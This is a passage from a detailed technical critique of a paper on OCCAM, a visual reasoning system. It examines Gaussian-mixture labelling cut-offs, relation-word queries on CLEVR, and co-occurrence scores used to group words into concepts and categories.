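where k is the number of parameters, n the number of logits and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better in this version, though some authors reverse the sign. One, two and three components have 2, 5 and 8 parameters. With 10,000 logits, each extra component therefore adds about 28 to the BIC and has to earn this back through a better fit. In the invented example, two components beat one by more than 6,000 points, while a third would describe nothing real and should usually lose.

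For real words, the result is harder to interpret, because BIC selects the number of Gaussians that describe the data well, which may differ from the number of groups. According to *Skewed Distributions or Transformations?* (2020), Gaussian mixtures tend to find too many groups when the groups are skewed or contain outliers. In a simulated example from *A fast and efficient Modal EM algorithm for Gaussian mixtures* (2020), the best model by BIC had three components for two groups, because one group was skewed and needed two components. BIC can also select too few. In *Modeling high energy cosmic rays mass composition data* (2013), it gave the correct number of components for one simulated dataset, but gave three for another that came from more than three.

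BIC is more likely to select extra components when the pool is large. With 10,000 logits, it favors a third component if that component improves the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0014 per logit, so even a slight skew could be enough. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (2021) reports a simulation in which BIC selected more components as the sample grew. With 1,000 data points, it never selected the correct number and always chose at least five.

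If model selection favours three components, researchers have reason to look at the histogram, but the result alone does not show that the word has three meanings or that the cut-off is wrong. If two of the three curves together form the lower peak, researchers can treat both as negatives and place the cut-off where their sum crosses the upper curve. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes a more systematic version of this idea, which merges components step by step until they correspond to groups. A result favouring one component is more informative, because it suggests that the word has no yes-or-no structure. A result favouring two components does not show that the word has this structure, because two components can also fit a single skewed peak better than one.

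Other checks don't depend on counting components. One is to count the logits with an uncertain posterior. In the invented example, only about 65 of the 10,000 have a posterior between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas a single peak split in two would usually have many more. Another is to refit the mixture on random halves of the pool to see whether the cut-off moves. The most direct check is to look at some of the objects just above and just below the cut-off. This needs a little human labelling, but it is the only check listed here that can reveal when the mixture has cleanly separated objects by the wrong property. If a network had confused "grey" with "cube", as the MAC network in the previous sections partly did, the logits for "grey" could form two distinct peaks that separate cubes from other shapes.

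Wang and colleagues do not report BIC values or similar checks for these fits. They chose two components because they saw two peaks.

### The classifiers trained on the labels

Wang and colleagues use the labels to train two classifiers, which they call the concept regression module. The first takes an object vector and a word vector and returns a number p between 0 and 1 indicating whether the word fits the object. The second takes two object vectors and a word vector and does the same for whether the word describes the first object's relation to the second. A single classifier handles all the property words, and the word vector specifies which one to test.

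Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between p and the label y:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

When the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. After six passes through the data, Wang and colleagues apply the classifiers to every object and every pair of objects, and count any output above 0.5 as a yes. Each object then has a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each property word. The later steps use these rows to find synonyms and categories.

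The classifiers put all words on a common scale, so 0.5 can serve as the cut-off for every word. They can also score words that do not appear in a picture's questions. But the original logits and cut-offs could do both, since researchers can query any word on any object and subtract that word's cut-off from its logit. Wang and colleagues do not compare the classifiers with this simpler option, so it is unclear how much the second stage adds.

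The classifier could in principle correct some mistakes. When a small proportion of labels are wrong at random, a classifier can often still learn the right rule, because most objects that look alike have the correct label. But the errors here are not random. Each label depends only on the object vector and the word, both of which the classifier receives. An object whose logit falls just below the cut-off gets a 0 every time. For property words, the labelling rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which a neural network can learn easily. A classifier that fits its training data well will therefore reproduce most of the mistakes.

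Any correction would more likely come from sharing one classifier between words. For example, a poor fit might give "matte" the wrong cut-off while "rubber" gets the right one. The two words name the same material in CLEVR, so their vectors may be similar, and the classifier might partly correct "matte" by treating it like "rubber". Sharing the classifier could also make "rubber" worse.

Other errors carry over to the classifier. If the mixture has split a single peak, the classifier learns an arbitrary distinction and may make it with high confidence. If the network has confused two concepts, the classifier learns to confuse them too. Because the classifier trains mostly on pictures whose questions mention the word, it may also be less reliable on pictures with no matching object.

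The labels also don't record how probable each assignment was, since logits of 0.42 and 4 are both labeled 1. Researchers could train on the posteriors instead or leave out uncertain cases. In the invented example, dropping the 65 or so logits with posteriors between 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce the wrong labels from 23 to six or seven. Wang and colleagues keep every object and use only the hard labels.

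The paper also does not report the classifiers' accuracy separately. It reports results from later steps, such as whether the recovered categories match CLEVR's and how well OCCAM answers questions using the classifiers' outputs, along with an example of an error. Those results would probably be poor if many labels were wrong, but they cannot show whether a particular mistake came from the network, the cut-off or the classifier. A direct test would be easy on CLEVR, because a program generated every scene and each object's true properties are available. Comparing these properties word by word with both the cut-off labels and the classifiers' outputs would show whether the second stage corrects errors or copies them.

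## Relation words and ambiguous pairs of objects

A relation word such as "left" describes a pair of objects, unlike a property word such as "red", so Wang and colleagues query it in two steps. They write one object into OCCAM's memory as the reference, then score every object in the picture against the word. The resulting logits separate less cleanly than those for property words, and the relations recovered from them can contradict each other.

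### The two-step query

The query for a relation word w is

R(vs, c_w, W(m₀, v₂)).

W is the write unit and v₂ is the vector of the reference object. The property query used the starting memory m₀, but here the read unit R gets the memory the network would have if it had put all its attention on v₂ in its first step. R then returns one logit per object. For "left", the logit of an object v₁ should be high if v₁ is to the left of v₂. The procedure repeats this with each object in the picture as the reference.

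Suppose a picture shows a cube on the far left and, towards the right, a sphere and a cylinder almost in line with each other. The sphere is slightly further left than the cylinder. With invented logits, the query for "left" might give:

| Object scored | Cube in memory | Sphere in memory | Cylinder in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | −0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sphere | −3 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cylinder | −4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

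If the cut-off for "left" is 0, the cube is correctly classified as left of both other objects, and neither of them as left of the cube. The sphere is also correctly classified as left of the cylinder. But the cylinder is wrongly classified as left of the sphere, because 0.2 is above the cut-off. The three diagonal entries compare each object with itself and have no use.

The two-step query is closer to an ordinary run than the property query is, because in training the read unit often receives "left" together with a remembered object. But the two-step query skips finding the reference object, a step where errors are common. In *Knowing Where to Look?*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018) examined the attention of two VQA networks of the time on questions about photographs and concluded that it was much less accurate when a question involved several objects. In one example, both networks wrongly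 focused on a laptop that a woman was using. Li and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy to object features that leave out the objects' locations. They give a handful of examples but no measured error rate. A network with this weakness could still do well on the two-step query, since researchers put the right object into its memory.

Substituting the write unit's equation into the read unit's gives the form of the logit. As the equations stand, with their additive constants restored,

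a(v₁, v₂) = v₁ᵀ G_w v₂ + g_w · v₁ + h_w · v₂ + b_w.

The word, m₀ and the trained weights determine G_w, g_w, h_w and b_w. The first term multiplies features of one object by features of the other, so the score can depend on how the two positions compare. The term h_w · v₂ depends only on the reference object, so, like b_w, it cancels out in the softmax and training does not constrain it. If it varies much between reference objects, pooling their logits will blur the peaks. Subtracting each reference object's average logit would not solve this, because it would also remove the real difference between a leftmost object, which has nothing to its left, and a rightmost one.

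### Overlapping peaks

Wang and colleagues fit the same two-Gaussian mixture to relation words as to property words. They describe the distribution for a relation word as "two interfering waves" and attribute the overlap to pairs of objects with no clear answer. For example, if two objects are at the same depth, "front" is inappropriate for either.

In CLEVR, however, every pair has an answer. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that matched the natural meaning of spatial prepositions, which depends on viewpoint and context, so their rule compares only the objects' positions relative to the camera's line of sight, however small the difference. The pairs in the middle of the distribution are therefore better described as hard to judge from the picture than as having no answer.

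The rule also fixes the proportion of positives. Exactly one of any two objects is to the left of the other, so "left" is true of exactly half the ordered pairs in every picture. Researchers therefore know the share of positives in advance for CLEVR's four relation words, whereas they have to get the share for "red" from the data. In the invented example, "left" should hold for three of the six pairs, but the cut-off labelled four as positive. Counting positives can reveal such an error without human labels, but it cannot show which pair is mislabelled.

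Overlap between positives and negatives causes labelling errors. Suppose the two are equally common, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 (all invented). The best cut-off, 0, then mislabels about 20% of pairs. In the earlier example for "red", the mixture mislabelled 0.2% of objects.

This example probably overstates the real error rate. Two equally common Gaussians with the same spread form two visible peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off then mislabels fewer than 16% of cases. The means in the example are only 1.67 standard deviations apart, so its histogram would have a single broad peak. Wang and colleagues do not report their error rate, but they saw two peaks for relation words, which suggests a lower rate than in the example if the peaks are roughly Gaussian.

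### Scores of objects against themselves

Wang and colleagues' published algorithm has another possible source of imprecision. When it collects logits for the mixture, it puts each object into memory in turn and records the scores of all objects in the picture, including the one in memory. When it assigns labels, it leaves out pairs of an object with itself. The diagonal of the table above therefore helps to set the cut-off, although none of its entries receives a label.

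In a scene with n objects, these self-scores make up 1/n of the pool, from a third in the smallest CLEVR scenes to a tenth in the largest. If all scene sizes were equally common, they would make up about 14% of the pool overall.

The harm depends on where the self-scores lie. If they look like ordinary negatives, the mixture overestimates the share of negatives. In the invented example, the cut-off would move from 0 to 0.2 and the error rate would rise only from 20.2% to about 20.6%. If they lie between the peaks, they fill in the dip between the two groups and widen both fitted curves. The worst case would be a tight cluster of self-scores far below all the other scores. EM could then fit one Gaussian to the self-scores and the other to all the real pairs, and nearly every real pair would be classified as positive.

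Nothing in the published results suggests that this worst case occurred, and the code that Wang and colleagues ran may have differed from the printed algorithm. A reimplementation should leave out the self-scores, which takes one extra condition in the loop.

### Abstaining from doubtful pairs

A simple response to overlap is to label only the pairs about which the mixture is confident. For the invented distribution, the trade-off is as follows:

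| Minimum posterior for a label | Pairs labelled | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (label everything) | 100% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 3% |

With a minimum of 0.9, a pair counts as positive if its logit is above 1.58 and negative if its logit is below −1.58. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 3,300 get a label, and about 160 of those labels are wrong. Labeling every pair would produce 2,000 wrong labels.

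CLEVR has so many pairs that losing two thirds of them would hardly matter. The bigger problem is that the remaining pairs are the easy ones. A classifier trained only on objects far apart in depth still has to classify near-ties later, because the final representation must cover every pair. It might do so successfully, since the features that distinguish near from far objects in clear cases should also be informative in near-ties. Wang and colleagues did not try training this way.

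Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, measured a similar trade-off on photographs. They trained a small model to predict whether a VLM's answer about a spatial relation was correct. Its inputs were the positions of the objects' boxes, how much the boxes overlapped, the object detector's confidence and the VLM's own confidence. BLIP-2, a VLM from 2023, answered only 54% of such questions correctly. Keeping the 23.7% of relations that the small model rated most trustworthy gave a precision of 76.8%, and keeping only 12.2% raised it to 84.3%. The test set had 312 relations, so the 84.3% figure is based on just 38 of them.

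Box overlap was a useful sign of ambiguity, and leaving it out lowered the AUC from 0.674 to 0.612. For OCCAM, overlap would have the advantage of not depending on the logits, so a pair with a confident logit but heavily overlapping boxes could also be a candidate for abstention.

### Soft labels and a "neither" group

Soft labels keep the doubtful pairs that abstention discards, and use the posterior itself as the classifier's target. In the invented distribution, a logit of 0.2 has a posterior of 0.57 and a logit of 2 has a posterior of 0.94, but hard labels turn both into 1. Training with cross-entropy on soft labels pushes the classifier's output towards 0.57 for a pair with a logit of 0.2, so the classifier learns to give less confident outputs where the network's scores are unclear.

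Soft labels do not change which side of the cut-off a pair falls on. If every output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the pair with 0.57 is still a yes. They help only in later steps that use the numbers, such as the one that compares the scores for "front" and "behind" and keeps the higher score.

Graded values are also useful for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. People accept "in front" for an object that stands somewhat to one side, but less readily the further it moves round. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rendered scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10 degrees, and asked nine VLMs whether a relation held. They compared the models' probabilities with two reference curves. One is 1 throughout the half-circle around the named direction and 0 elsewhere, and the other changes gradually, following a cosine.

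CLEVR's rule corresponds to the half-circle. An object 80 degrees away from straight in front counts fully as "in front", while a cosine curve such as (1 + cos θ)/2 would give it 0.59. The posterior from a mixture may be close to 0.5 because the word fits the arrangement poorly or because another object hides half of the one in question, and its value doesn't show which.

Another option is a mixture of three Gaussians, with the middle one representing pairs in which neither object is in front of or behind the other. This matches Wang and colleagues' explanation of the overlap. It would also treat both directions alike, since neither of two objects at the same depth is in front of the other.

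In CLEVR, though, "neither" is never the correct answer. If a question asks how many cubes are behind a cylinder and the only cube is barely behind it, a "neither" label produces a count of 0 where the dataset expects 1. The middle group may also not be a distinct group, because differences in depth vary continuously. A third Gaussian would then describe only the dip between the two peaks, or, if the pool includes self-scores, it might describe those instead.

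Researchers who know the objects' true positions can define near-ties directly. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes rendered with CLEVR's software and applies a margin of 0.2 distance units when deriving the relations between objects. Its scoring gives credit for either answer in borderline cases, but never for the opposite direction. Researchers could use such positions to check whether the doubtful logits of a network like OCCAM come from near-ties. Wang and colleagues do not report such a check.

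### Disagreement between people

Even a perfect cut-off can give a different answer from the one a speaker meant, because people use spatial words differently. For *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) collected captions for photographs, such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench." The plant is on the left for the viewer but on the right from the bench's own orientation. Liu and colleagues told annotators to accept a caption if it was true from either point of view.

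Even with this generous rule, all the annotators who checked a caption agreed with its original label for only 69.1% of captions. At least two thirds agreed for 85.6%, and Liu and colleagues dropped the rest. Carelessness must explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because two new annotators later matched the labels of the remaining captions 95.4% of the time.

The rule of accepting either viewpoint may also explain a result from Imran and Lee, who used this dataset. They tried to predict whether a VLM's answer was correct by comparing it with the positions of the two boxes, which worked no better than guessing (AUC 0.493). Box positions reflect only the viewer's perspective, while the labels also allow the object's own.

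CLEVR's spheres and cylinders have no front of their own, which removes this ambiguity, but "in front of the ball" can still mean the side nearer the speaker or the side farther away. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, showed people drawings of such arrangements from above and asked them to describe the positions from a depicted observer's point of view. Among US English speakers, 63.6% of the responses treated the nearer side as the front and 24.6% the farther side. The figures were 79.7% and 8.7% for German speakers, and 11.5% and 54.8% for Tongan speakers, who mostly preferred the farther side.

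CLEVR uses the same convention as most English speakers in this study, and because a program generated all its answers, a network trained on it is never trained on the other convention. With questions written by people, two speakers could describe the same clear arrangement in opposite ways. Neither a large difference in depth nor abstaining from near-ties would resolve that ambiguity.

### Two objects, each in front of the other

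Wang and colleagues give an example of a relation error in their appendix. The picture contains three objects: a large brown metal cylinder (object 0), a large red matte cube (object 1) and a large purple metal cylinder (object 2). The question asks how many large matte cubes are behind the big brown metal cylinder. The correct answer is 1, but OCCAM answered 0 when working from the recovered concepts instead of the image.

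The accompanying table lists a relation for every ordered pair. The left–right entries are consistent and place the objects in the order 0, 2, 1. The depth entries are:

| Pair | Recovered relation |
|---|---|
| Cylinder 0 relative to cube 1 | In front |
| Cube 1 relative to cylinder 0 | In front |
| Cylinder 0 relative to cylinder 2 | In front |
| Cylinder 2 relative to cylinder 0 | Behind |
| Cube 1 relative to cylinder 2 | In front |
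| Cylinder 2 relative to cube 1 | Behind |

In the original table, the brown cylinder and the red cube are each in front of the other, which is impossible whether the table is read by rows or by columns. Since the correct answer is 1, the cube must be behind the cylinder, so the first row is right and the second is wrong. The system had recovered the correct order in one direction, but the question required the other. OCCAM correctly answered a second question about the same picture, on the colour of the rubber cube, because that question did not depend on the relation.

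The method treats "front" and "behind" as mutually exclusive, but only within each ordered pair, where it sets the higher of the two words' scores to 1 and the other to 0. "Cube relative to cylinder" and "cylinder relative to cube" are separate inputs to the classifier, and no step compares their results. This is how the table can describe an impossible scene even though all six rows satisfy the exclusivity rule.

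A simple remedy is to decide both directions together. For "front", one can subtract the logit for (v₂, v₁) from the logit for (v₁, v₂) and treat v₁ as the object in front if the result is positive. Swapping the objects changes only the sign, so the two directions are always consistent. The word's constant b_w cancels out, so this rule needs no cut-off. In the invented example for "left", the rule correctly picks the sphere, which scores 0.6 to the cylinder's 0.2.

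The difference also combines two measurements of the same fact. With the invented means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the error rate would fall from 20% to 12% if the errors in the two directions were independent. They probably aren't, because misjudging one object's depth affects both logits, so the real gain would be smaller. The rule works only for relations that hold in exactly one direction, so it would be wrong for "near", which holds in both.

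Current VLMs also give conflicting answers when a question swaps the two objects. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked ten of them how one object was positioned relative to another, such as left or right, or above or below, then asked again with the objects swapped. Five models made no mistakes on simple synthetic scenes. On photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right only 81.03% of the time. If the swapped questions were equally hard and the model answered each version independently, it would get both right 78.9% of the time, so knowing one relation seems to have helped it little with the reverse. Two text-only language models that received written descriptions of the scenes never got both versions right, and their accuracy was 50% because they nearly always answered "left" or "above".

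VLMs can confuse which object is the reference, but OCCAM's query cannot. Song and colleagues estimated how a model's internal vector for an object typically differs between questions about where the object is and questions that use it as the reference. In all nine settings they tested, strengthening this difference while the model answered made its answers more consistent under reversal. Pixtral, another VLM, got both versions right for 72.3% of photograph questions, up from 69.1%. OCCAM's query always puts the reference into memory and scores the other object, so its contradictions must come from the scores themselves.

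A model's answers can be consistent for every pair of objects in both orders and still describe an impossible scene, such as one where A is in front of B, B is in front of C, and C is in front of A. Vellamcheti and colleagues check whether all of a model's answers about a scene can hold in a single arrangement. For their CLEVR-style scenes, this was true of 46.3% of outputs, averaged over five models and three ways of presenting the scene. When the scenes were presented as images, the figure ranged from 7% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task is harder than OCCAM's because most questions ask how the scene would look from a viewpoint the model has not seen. But it is more lenient in one respect, because a model can avoid contradictions by leaving out doubtful relations, whereas OCCAM has to choose "front" or "behind" for every ordered pair.

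In 43.0% of cases, the answers were compatible with each other but included at least one mistake. A rule that forces consistency can also produce such answers. For the brown cylinder and the red cube, the rule would have removed the contradiction, but possibly by placing the cube in front in both directions, which would have left the count at 0.

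## Grouping words into concepts and categories

The classifiers evaluate each word separately. They may label an object both "small" and "tiny", but nothing so far links those two words or prevents an object from being labeled both a cube and a ball. Wang and colleagues find these relationships by counting how often two words describe the same objects. They treat words that describe the same objects as synonyms, which together form a concept, and words that never describe the same object as alternatives within a category, or super concept.

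### The table of objects and words

Stacking the objects' rows of zeros and ones gives a table for the whole dataset, with one column for each property word. Relation words have a table of their own, with a row for each ordered pair of objects in the same picture. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first kind with four objects:

| Object | small | tiny | big | cube | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
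| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score for two words a and b is

θ(a, b) = P(a | b) + P(b | a) = n_ab / n_b + n_ab / n_a,

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of objects that each word fits and n_ab is the number that both fit. P(a | b) is the share of b's objects that a also fits. The score runs from 0 to 2.

"Small" and "tiny" both fit objects 1 and 3, so their score is 2/2 + 2/2 = 2. "Cube" and "ball" share no objects, so their score is 0. "Small" and "cube" each fit two objects but share only object 1, so their score is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

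Data mining researchers call half of this score the Kulczynski measure and use it to find products that people buy together. It ignores cases where neither item appears, which Barsky, Kim and colleagues (2012) consider an advantage in *Mining Flipping Correlations from Large Datasets with Taxonomies*. In one of their examples, two items appear in 200 purchases each and in 4 together. Chance would produce 2 joint purchases if there were 20,000 purchases in all, but 20 if there were 2,000. A measure that compares joint purchases with chance would therefore show a positive association with the larger total and a negative one with the smaller, while the Kulczynski measure is 0.02 in both cases. For the same reason, adding a thousand pictures of empty sky to a dataset would not change OCCAM's score for "sofa" and "couch".

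### Sorting the pairs

Wang and colleagues score pairs of property words and fit a three-component Gaussian mixture to the scores, with the means initialized at 0, 1 and 2. Pairs in the top component are synonyms, pairs in the middle are unrelated, and pairs in the bottom component are mutually exclusive. A concept is a set of words that are all synonyms of each other. A super concept is a set of concepts in which any two words from different concepts exclude each other.

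Wang and colleagues reverse the two extremes in their method section. They write that the score approaches 0 for synonyms and 2 for exclusive words, and they assign the mixture's components accordingly. Their formula gives the opposite, and they correctly report in their results section that on CLEVR, synonyms score close to 2 and words from the same category score close to 0. Anyone who implemented the method section as written would merge "red" and "blue" into one concept and treat "small" and "tiny" as exclusive.

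Unrelated words do not all score 1. If two words are independent, P(a | b) is simply P(a), so the score is the sum of their frequencies, P(a) + P(b). Johnson and colleagues gave CLEVR's objects random shapes, sizes, materials and colours. If all values are equally common, a colour word fits one object in eight, a shape word one in three, and a size or material word one in two. The 27 property words that Wang and colleagues group form 351 pairs, which should score as follows if the labels are perfect:

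| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 19 | 2 |
| Size and material | 20 | 1 |
| Shape and size, or shape and material | 90 | 0.83 |
| Colour and size, or colour and material | 72 | 0.63 |
| Colour and shape | 80 | 0.46 |
| Exclusive words | 70 | 0 |

Fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 would classify all 80 pairs of a colour and a shape as exclusive. The mixture can avoid this because its middle mean can move from 1 to about 0.67, the average for unrelated pairs.

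The mixture is hardly needed for relation words, because a person could read the groups directly from the scores. CLEVR's four relation words form only six pairs, fewer than the mixture's eight parameters. "Left" and "right" should score 0, as should "front" and "behind". The other four pairs should score about 1, since each word fits half of the ordered pairs of objects. None of the six pairs are synonyms, so the data for the third component may have come from pairing each word with itself, which the printed definition does not exclude and which always gives a score of 2.

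### Full recovery on CLEVR

On CLEVR, the method sorts the 27 words into fifteen concepts, putting "metal", "metallic" and "shiny" together, for example, and "cubes" and "blocks" with "cube". The fifteen concepts form four super concepts, which correspond to colour, shape, size and material. The relation words form two more, left–right and front–behind. Wang and colleagues report that these groupings match the definitions in CLEVR's generator perfectly. The method does not name the categories, so a person still has to recognise that one of the sets contains colours.

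Full recovery doesn't require perfect labels. If every word had the wrong label for a random 5% of objects, exclusive pairs would score between 0.17 and 0.19, unrelated pairs between 0.51 and 1.00, and synonyms between 1.73 and 1.81. These ranges are far enough apart that the mixture could still sort every pair correctly. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers have not systematically confused words, but weak evidence about how many individual objects they get wrong.

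CLEVR also suits the method unusually well, because its generator gives every object exactly one value in each category and chooses the values independently. In the CLEVR variant that Marois and colleagues used, shape and colour are not independent. Cubes and cylinders never share a colour in the training scenes, and no cylinder is grey, blue, brown or yellow. Even with perfect labels, "cylinder" would therefore score 0 with those four colours. The five words would then meet the definition of a super concept, as would the eight colours, and Wang and colleagues give no rule for choosing between overlapping categories.

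In *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning*, Han, Mao and colleagues (2020) trained networks on scenes with a similar bias, but also used written questions to teach them that "cube" describes shape rather than colour. This gives the networks the category knowledge that Wang and colleagues want to discover.

### Rare words and general words

The vocabulary for photographs is much larger, and the score is harder to interpret. The following table uses invented counts for 10,000 objects. The last column is the number of objects that both words fit, divided by the number expected by chance.

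| Words | Objects each word fits | Objects both fit | Score | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" and "couch" | 300 and 300 | 285 | 1.90 | 32 |
| "animal" and "dog" | 1,000 and 200 | 200 | 1.20 | 10 |
| "large" and "smooth" | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "black" and "white" | 1,000 and 1,500 | 200 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| "striped" and "rusty" | 100 and 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| "open" and "closed" | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

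"Striped" and "rusty" are unrelated in this example, but their score of 0.02 is almost the same as that of "open" and "closed", which exclude each other. Any two rare, independent words look exclusive because the sum of their frequencies is close to zero. The score can be low even when two items are positively associated. In the example from Barsky and colleagues with 20,000 purchases, people bought the two items together twice as often as chance predicts, yet OCCAM's score would be only 0.04.

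Descriptions of photographs often contain rare words. *Visual Genome* (2016), the collection of annotated photographs on which GQA is based, has 1.6 million attribute labels for 13,041 attributes, an average of about 120 per attribute. GQA excludes rare terms, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

The ratio to chance separates "striped" and "rusty" from "open" and "closed" only if there are enough data. Two independent words that each apply to 1% of 10,000 objects should share one object on average, but they would share none about 37% of the time, so a count of zero is weak evidence that the words exclude each other. With 100,000 objects, they should share ten on average, and a count of zero would be strong evidence.

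Adding the two probabilities also discards the difference between them, which is needed to recognise that one word is more general than the other. Every dog is an animal, so P(animal | dog) is 1, while P(dog | animal) is 0.2. Their sum is 1.2, which is close to the score of two common but unrelated words. If dogs made up 90% of the animals in the pictures, the sum would be 1.9 and the method would classify "animal" and "dog" as synonyms. Barsky and colleagues list five measures, from the smaller of the two probabilities to the larger, but they all have the same problem because each reduces the pair to one number.

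For each pair of words, Han and colleagues' system computes both conditional probabilities and the logarithm of the ratio to chance, and feeds the three values separately into a small network that predicts how the words are related. The system computes the probabilities from learned word vectors instead of counts. The small network learns from questions such as whether red and green describe the same property of objects, so it needs examples of the relations that Wang and colleagues try to recover without labels.

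### Black and white zebras

For GQA, Wang and colleagues show the individual conditional probabilities rather than their sum, and only for selected words. They don't report a complete set of recovered categories to compare with GQA's own. They describe "yellow" and "orange", and "concrete" and "stone", as highly correlated pairs that "can be grouped into a single concept". They name "flying" and "standing", and "pointy" and "sandy", as exclusive pairs that could form super concepts.

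These examples are less convincing than the CLEVR results. Yellow and orange are different colours, so by the paper's definitions they should be exclusive members of one category. They may have a high score because some objects contain both colours, others have a colour in between, or the classifiers confuse the two. "Pointy" and "sandy" have the opposite problem. They seldom describe the same object, but one describes shape and the other material or texture, so they are not alternatives in any ordinary category.

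Words can exclude each other because they apply to different kinds of thing. "Parked" describes cars and "barefoot" describes people, so they should almost never describe the same object. *Visual Genome* contains graphs that link attributes describing the same objects, and groups of linked attributes were good clues to the type of object. Counting how often words describe the same object may therefore separate words for cars from words for people more readily than colours from materials.

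Wang and colleagues point out two further difficulties. An object can have several colours, as with a grey and blue sky or a black and white zebra. Colours also come in degrees, like light and dark blue, which a table of zeros and ones cannot express.

Multicoloured objects are a problem for the way OCCAM uses the categories. It sets a concept's value for an object to the highest classifier output among the concept's synonyms, then keeps only the highest value within each super concept, as with "front" and "behind". This helps in CLEVR, where an object with outputs of 0.9 for "cube" and 0.6 for "cylinder" can only be one of them. But for a zebra with outputs of 0.95 for "white" and 0.9 for "black" (invented numbers), the same rule would discard "black", which is also correct. Wang and colleagues therefore use graded values on GQA.

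Hudson and Manning sorted GQA's attributes into categories using word-vector distances, then corrected the result by hand. *Visually Grounded VQA by Lattice-based Retrieval* (2022) counts 617 attribute names in 39 categories, including one for attributes that fit nowhere else. Even after the manual correction, some categories overlap. "Little", for example, belongs to both size and age, so a method that assigned every word to exactly one category could not reproduce these categories.

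### Comparing the scores with human judgement

Wang and colleagues also compared the GQA results with human judgement, using the 98 most common single words for describing objects. For each word, annotators chose two synonyms and two "uncorrelated" words from the other 97, then ranked the four by similarity to the original word. Wang and colleagues use "uncorrelated" to mean a word from the same super concept, such as another colour.

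They then tried to predict the annotators' choices. They predicted "synonym" if the conditional probability of the chosen word, given the original, was above 0.5, and "uncorrelated" otherwise. For comparison, they did the same with GloVe word vectors, which reflect how words are used in large collections of text, but predicted "synonym" if the similarity between the two vectors was above 0.21. They chose this threshold to maximize GloVe's accuracy.

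| Measure | Concepts from OCCAM | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on synonyms | 92.35% | 76.02% |
| Accuracy on "uncorrelated" words | 63.78% | 60.71% |
| Overall accuracy | 78.06% | 68.37% |
| Distance from human rankings (lower is better) | 0.2585 | 0.3418 |

OCCAM's concepts got 181 of 196 synonym choices right, compared with 149 for GloVe, a clear advantage. For "uncorrelated" words, OCCAM's concepts got 125 of 196 right and GloVe got 119, a difference too small to mean much.

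The ranking distance is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Four words make six pairs. On average, OCCAM's ranking differed from the human one on about 1.6 of them and GloVe's on about 2.1, while a random ranking would differ on three.

OCCAM started its training on GQA with GloVe vectors, so the comparison shows what learning from pictures and questions added to GloVe, not how two independent methods differ. GloVe may also have contributed to OCCAM's errors. Opposites such as "open" and "closed" appear in similar sentences, so they tend to have similar vectors. OCCAM's classifiers take a word's vector as input and may give similar outputs for such words unless training has moved their vectors apart.

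The 92.35% figure probably measures a looser relation than synonymy. Few of the 98 words can have two true synonyms among the other 97, so annotators must often have chosen the closest words available. The 63.78% figure may also overstate how well the method finds categories, because the test has only two outcomes. It counts a pair of unrelated words with a conditional probability of 0.1 as "uncorrelated", just like an exclusive pair, but the method has to tell these apart to build categories. The study used only the most common words, so it provides little evidence about the problem with rare words.

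The gap between the two accuracies also depends on the threshold. Raising it above 0.5 would produce fewer "synonym" predictions, which would lower the accuracy on synonyms and raise it on "uncorrelated" words. Wang and colleagues did not tune this threshold or report results for other values.

### Why synonyms are easier to find than categories

Two words score close to 2 only if each fits nearly all the objects that the other fits. This rarely happens by chance unless both words fit almost everything. Rarity also matters less for synonyms, because two words that fit the same hundred objects score as high as two that fit the same ten thousand. The main errors are treating words with very similar meanings as synonyms, and treating a general word as a synonym for a specific kind that accounts for nearly all its examples. A score close to 0 has many more possible causes. The words may be alternatives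 in one category, both be rare, or apply to different kinds of thing.

Wang and colleagues explain the poor result for "uncorrelated" words by noting that alternatives can also score well above 0. Their examples are the zebra, which is both black and white, and the words "leafy" and "leafless", which both describe the state of a plant. Objects with two colours are a problem for exclusive categories, but they do not seem sufficient to explain this result. An "uncorrelated" word counted as an error only when it applied to more than half of the original word's objects, and this happened for 71 of the 196. Most black objects are not white, and a leafy plant is seldom leafless, so many of the underlying labels must be wrong.

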